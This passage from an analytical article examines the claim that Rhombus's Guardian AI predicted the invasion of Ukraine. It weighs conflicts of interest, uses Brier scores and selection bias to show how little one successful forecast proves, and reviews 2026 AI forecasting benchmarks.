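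They also wrote that the forecast and Raven Sentry's warnings in Afghanistan "demonstrate the clear advantages AI could have" in this work. A reported success can't demonstrate that. But their main finding was that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints or their consequences. The two statements are compatible, since an unreliable system can still get one big forecast right, but a reader who saw only the sentence about Rhombus would misunderstand what the study found.

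The team reviewed three years of academic and other literature, looked at commercial tools, and interviewed British and American officials, academics and people from industry. This is a good way to learn what experts believe the tools can do, but it is much less informative than giving competing tools the same questions and scoring their answers. Balakrishnan and colleagues noted that comparing tools was difficult because developers measured performance in different ways.

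They identified two main obstacles, one of which was scarce data. Most conflict datasets held dozens or hundreds of examples at best, while a good general model would ideally have tens of thousands. Weather forecasters have an easier job, since even a cyclone is an extreme version of an ordinary storm.

The other obstacle is that wars depend on the decisions of a few people, who may be impulsive or deceptive. Even good classified intelligence often leaves their intentions unclear. The study compares the problem to predicting a forest fire, where analysts can track the tinder and kindling without knowing when someone will strike the match.

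### A four-month forecast

Balakrishnan and colleagues sorted existing models by what they predict and how far ahead. The time windows in their table don't quite match the ones in their text.

| What the model predicts | Example | Window in the table | Window in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of political instability | A map of countries at risk | Years | Two years, by some vendors' claims |
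| Outcome of an expected event | An election result | Months | Weeks |
| Location of an event | Where troops might go next | Days to weeks | Often a week or less |

Four months fits the middle row of the table, but an invasion doesn't belong in that row. People know in advance when an election will happen, whereas in October 2021 the question was whether Russia would invade at all. Models that try to predict a specific event had the shortest windows.

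If Guardian gave an 80% chance of a full-scale invasion by the end of February, it did something that the study's experts thought no tool could do reliably. An 80% chance of major fighting, with no deadline, would be much closer to the instability scores that other vendors were already selling. Without a known deadline, it is unclear which kind of tool Guardian was.

### Who vouches for Guardian

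SCSP is not a neutral judge, because Rhombus sponsors its expo. SCSP announced Rhombus's lead sponsorship for 2025 on April 2, the same month it published the study. A year later, SCSP quoted its president, Ylli Bajraktari, crediting Rhombus with "the predictive foresight necessary to maintain our competitive edge." That praise goes well beyond what SCSP's researchers had found.

The money does not seem to have influenced the study's conclusion, which does not help a company that sells predictions. The recommendations could help one, because Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted the American and British governments to fund a large programme in which several vendors would each build models, and Rhombus would be an obvious candidate. SCSP also has a link to another company in the field. William Usher, its senior director for intelligence, sits on the product advisory board of Anadyr Horizon, according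 to The Cipher Brief's *Dr. Arvid Bell*.

General McChrystal is the best-known person to vouch for Guardian, but he advises Rhombus, so his confidence in it is not independent evidence that it works. He does have relevant experience. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), he recalled tracking the Taliban through the price of fruit in southern Afghanistan. Farmers had to send grapes and pomegranates to Pakistan for cold storage and truck them back, and bribes at Taliban checkpoints pushed up the price. His example shows how business data can reveal military activity, but that activity was already under way.

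The newspaper also interviewed Henry Wilkinson, chief intelligence officer at the risk consultancy Dragonfly, who has no stated connection to Rhombus. He thought AI would probably have given "slightly more objective diagnoses" of the countries that rose up in the Arab Spring than many Middle East experts did. His view modestly supports AI forecasting, but he did not assess what Guardian had predicted about Ukraine.

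The Decoder reported that an unnamed source in British Defence Intelligence wished Britain had had such algorithms before the invasion. That doesn't contradict Rhombus, whose client was American, but it suggests that the forecast wasn't shared widely, even with one of the two governments best informed about Russia's plans.

### The sceptics

Bajak quoted three sceptics in the article that made the 80% figure public. They discussed AI in intelligence generally, and none assessed Guardian.

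William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, said American defence officials had promised revolutions before, including the electronic battlefield in Vietnam and the Star Wars missile shield of the 1980s, "only to find them fall short." That history is a reason to start out doubtful about any such product, but it doesn't show whether a particular forecast was good.

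Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, raised an objection that applies more directly to Guardian. He compared intelligence analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. Open-source data is especially vulnerable to such tampering. An army that knows someone is watching the shops near its bases can buy supplies for a campaign it doesn't intend to fight, or buy them somewhere else. Russia had little reason to stage purchases for Guardian in 2021, when few people had heard of it, but publicity about the method gives future adversaries a reason to do so.

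The 2026 results below are hard to reconcile with Brown's other complaint, that the models merely predict and don't reason. That was a common view of language models in 2024.

Linda Weissgold, the former CIA deputy director, doubted that a president would accept a warning from a black box, but she expected war-gaming to be a "killer app" for the technology. Her objection was to the lack of explanation, and Rhombus might be able to answer it if analysts can trace an alert to particular purchases and images, as the Defense Intelligence Agency required for Sable Spear.

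POGO went further than these critics by investigating Rhombus itself. It found from records that the company's sales pitch didn't always match reality. That is a good reason to ask for documents before believing the Ukraine claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Guardian reportedly gave the invasion an 80% chance, so its forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 because the invasion happened.

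That is an excellent score, but someone who predicts certain war every year would have scored a perfect 0 on the same event. We need to see the other forecasts to judge whether the score reflects expertise.

Suppose Guardian gave an 80% chance to each of ten possible attacks, and two of them happened. The two hits score 0.04 each and the eight false alarms score (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 each, so the average is:

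(2 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.52

Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, less than half as much. If eight of the ten attacks had happened instead, Guardian would have scored 0.16, and its 80% forecasts would have matched how often attacks occurred. The Ukraine forecast could be part of either record, and Rhombus could advertise it equally well in both cases.

How much one correct forecast should persuade a buyer depends on who picked it. Suppose the buyer thinks Guardian is equally likely to be good, meaning that 80% of the events it rates 80% likely happen, or poor, meaning that only 20% do. If the buyer picks one of these forecasts at random and it came true, the probability that Guardian is good rises from 50% to 80%.

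Suppose the company made ten independent forecasts and chose which one to talk about. A good system would almost certainly have a success to show, but so would a poor one 89% of the time, since its chance of missing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Hearing about a success would therefore raise the buyer's estimate that the system is good from 50% to only about 53%.

Rhombus may not have had ten such forecasts to choose from, because full-scale invasions are rare. If this was the only time Guardian gave one a probability that high, the 80% answer is closer to the truth. The number of alarms Guardian raised matters as much as the one that came true, but Rhombus has not published that number.

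### Two companies, one invasion

The same selection happens across the industry, because companies that expected Putin to back down don't advertise it. Anadyr Horizon, the New York company that Usher advises, also says its Red Horizon platform predicted the invasion's "core escalation dynamics" 75 days ahead, according to *AI's Crystal Ball* (2026), an article on BriefGlance, a little-known business news site.

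By about December 11, 2021, 75 days before the invasion, the CIA's director had already concluded that Putin would invade. A more basic problem is that Anadyr's founders started the company in 2024, after the invasion, according to The Hustle's *The 'peace tech' company making bets on war*.

BriefGlance wrote that the result came from "controlled simulations", so Anadyr may have rerun the events of 2021 after the war began. The company may instead be counting the war games its founders used to run with admirals, generals and ambassadors. Startups Magazine's *How any company can become a peace tech startup* credited those exercises with anticipating the invasion before the team turned to AI. That might have been impressive, but the credit would belong to the participants rather than to AI.

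Reruns are poor evidence because a model may have read about the war in training, or its search tool may turn up an article written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters, describes one system that scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median expert (lower is better). Its developers found possible leaks of later information in 1.65% of its search results. The margin is so small that even a few leaks could account for it.

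Rhombus's claim is better than Anadyr's in one important respect, because Rhombus is supposed to have delivered its forecast to a client before the invasion. A dated copy of that forecast would make its claim much stronger than Anadyr's.

### A record nobody can see

Rhombus may have a good record that it isn't free to publish. Bajak reported that the company declines to name its government customers, which is normal in intelligence work. Publishing a list of Guardian's past warnings could also show an adversary which of its own activities outsiders can see.

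In fairness to Rhombus, even an honest published record might make a warning system look worse than it is, because warnings are supposed to change what happens. If Guardian predicts an attack, the US threatens sanctions and the adversary backs down, the forecast is recorded as a false alarm and worsens Guardian's Brier score, even though the warning was useful.

While the record is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is good or bad. Yet someone was willing to release at least the success, the 80% figure. A client could also publish an average score without revealing any targets or sources. Rhombus says it alerts customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, and these alerts would be well suited to scoring because launches are frequent and other governments usually announce them. Officials could count how many alerts were followed by a launch and how many were not.

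### AI forecasting in 2026

The SCSP and Turing finding was reasonable in April 2025, but AI has since improved so much at forecasting world events that the finding is out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, which largely prevents leaks. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction websites.

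Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Many of the questions also had little to do with geopolitics, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so it may have been copying the market. A government trying to foresee a secret invasion would often have no market prices to use.

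Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but these criticisms are fair. The criticism about old human scores doesn't apply to the forecasting website Metaculus, which runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters every season. Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that humans were still well ahead, but that was soon out of date.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the AI team by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that, for the first time, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal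 contest on a wide variety of events.

These results make it easier to believe that a company could sell good AI forecasts today, but they give much less support to a forecast from 2021. The best bots were still clearly losing to professionals in mid-2025, so if Guardian's software had matched good human judgment on its own four years earlier, it would have been far ahead of other systems. Guardian had data that ordinary bots lack, but the bots' record still makes it more likely that human analysts supplied much of the judgment behind the 80%.

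The progress of the best systems also doesn't show that every product using AI forecasts well. In the summer contest, a team of the ten best bots roughly tied with the professionals, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. To judge Guardian, a buyer would need its own score. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Torchcast, but none from Rhombus.

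It is also unclear how well these abilities carry over to more unusual questions. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, which is about how much more likely one event becomes if another happens. Officials deciding how to respond to a warning need answers to such questions, such as whether sanctions or weapons deliveries would make an attack less likely.

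The recent test closest to Guardian's task used the 2026 war in the Middle East. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments from the war's early stages and gave leading language models only the news available at each one. They asked the models 42 questions that later events could settle. The war began after the models' training ended, so they could not answer from memory.

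The models often reasoned well about strategy, considering leaders' incentives and military constraints as well as their statements. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors and ambiguous signals. If Guardian has the same strengths and weaknesses, it would be better at analyzing Russia's supplies and purchases than at inferring Putin's intentions.

Some of the models anticipated escalation before the fighting started, but the earliest of the 11 moments was February 27, one day before the first strikes, when the crisis was already in the news. Li and colleagues also picked their moments from a crisis that became a war, so their study can't show how often the same models would have predicted escalation in a crisis that didn't.
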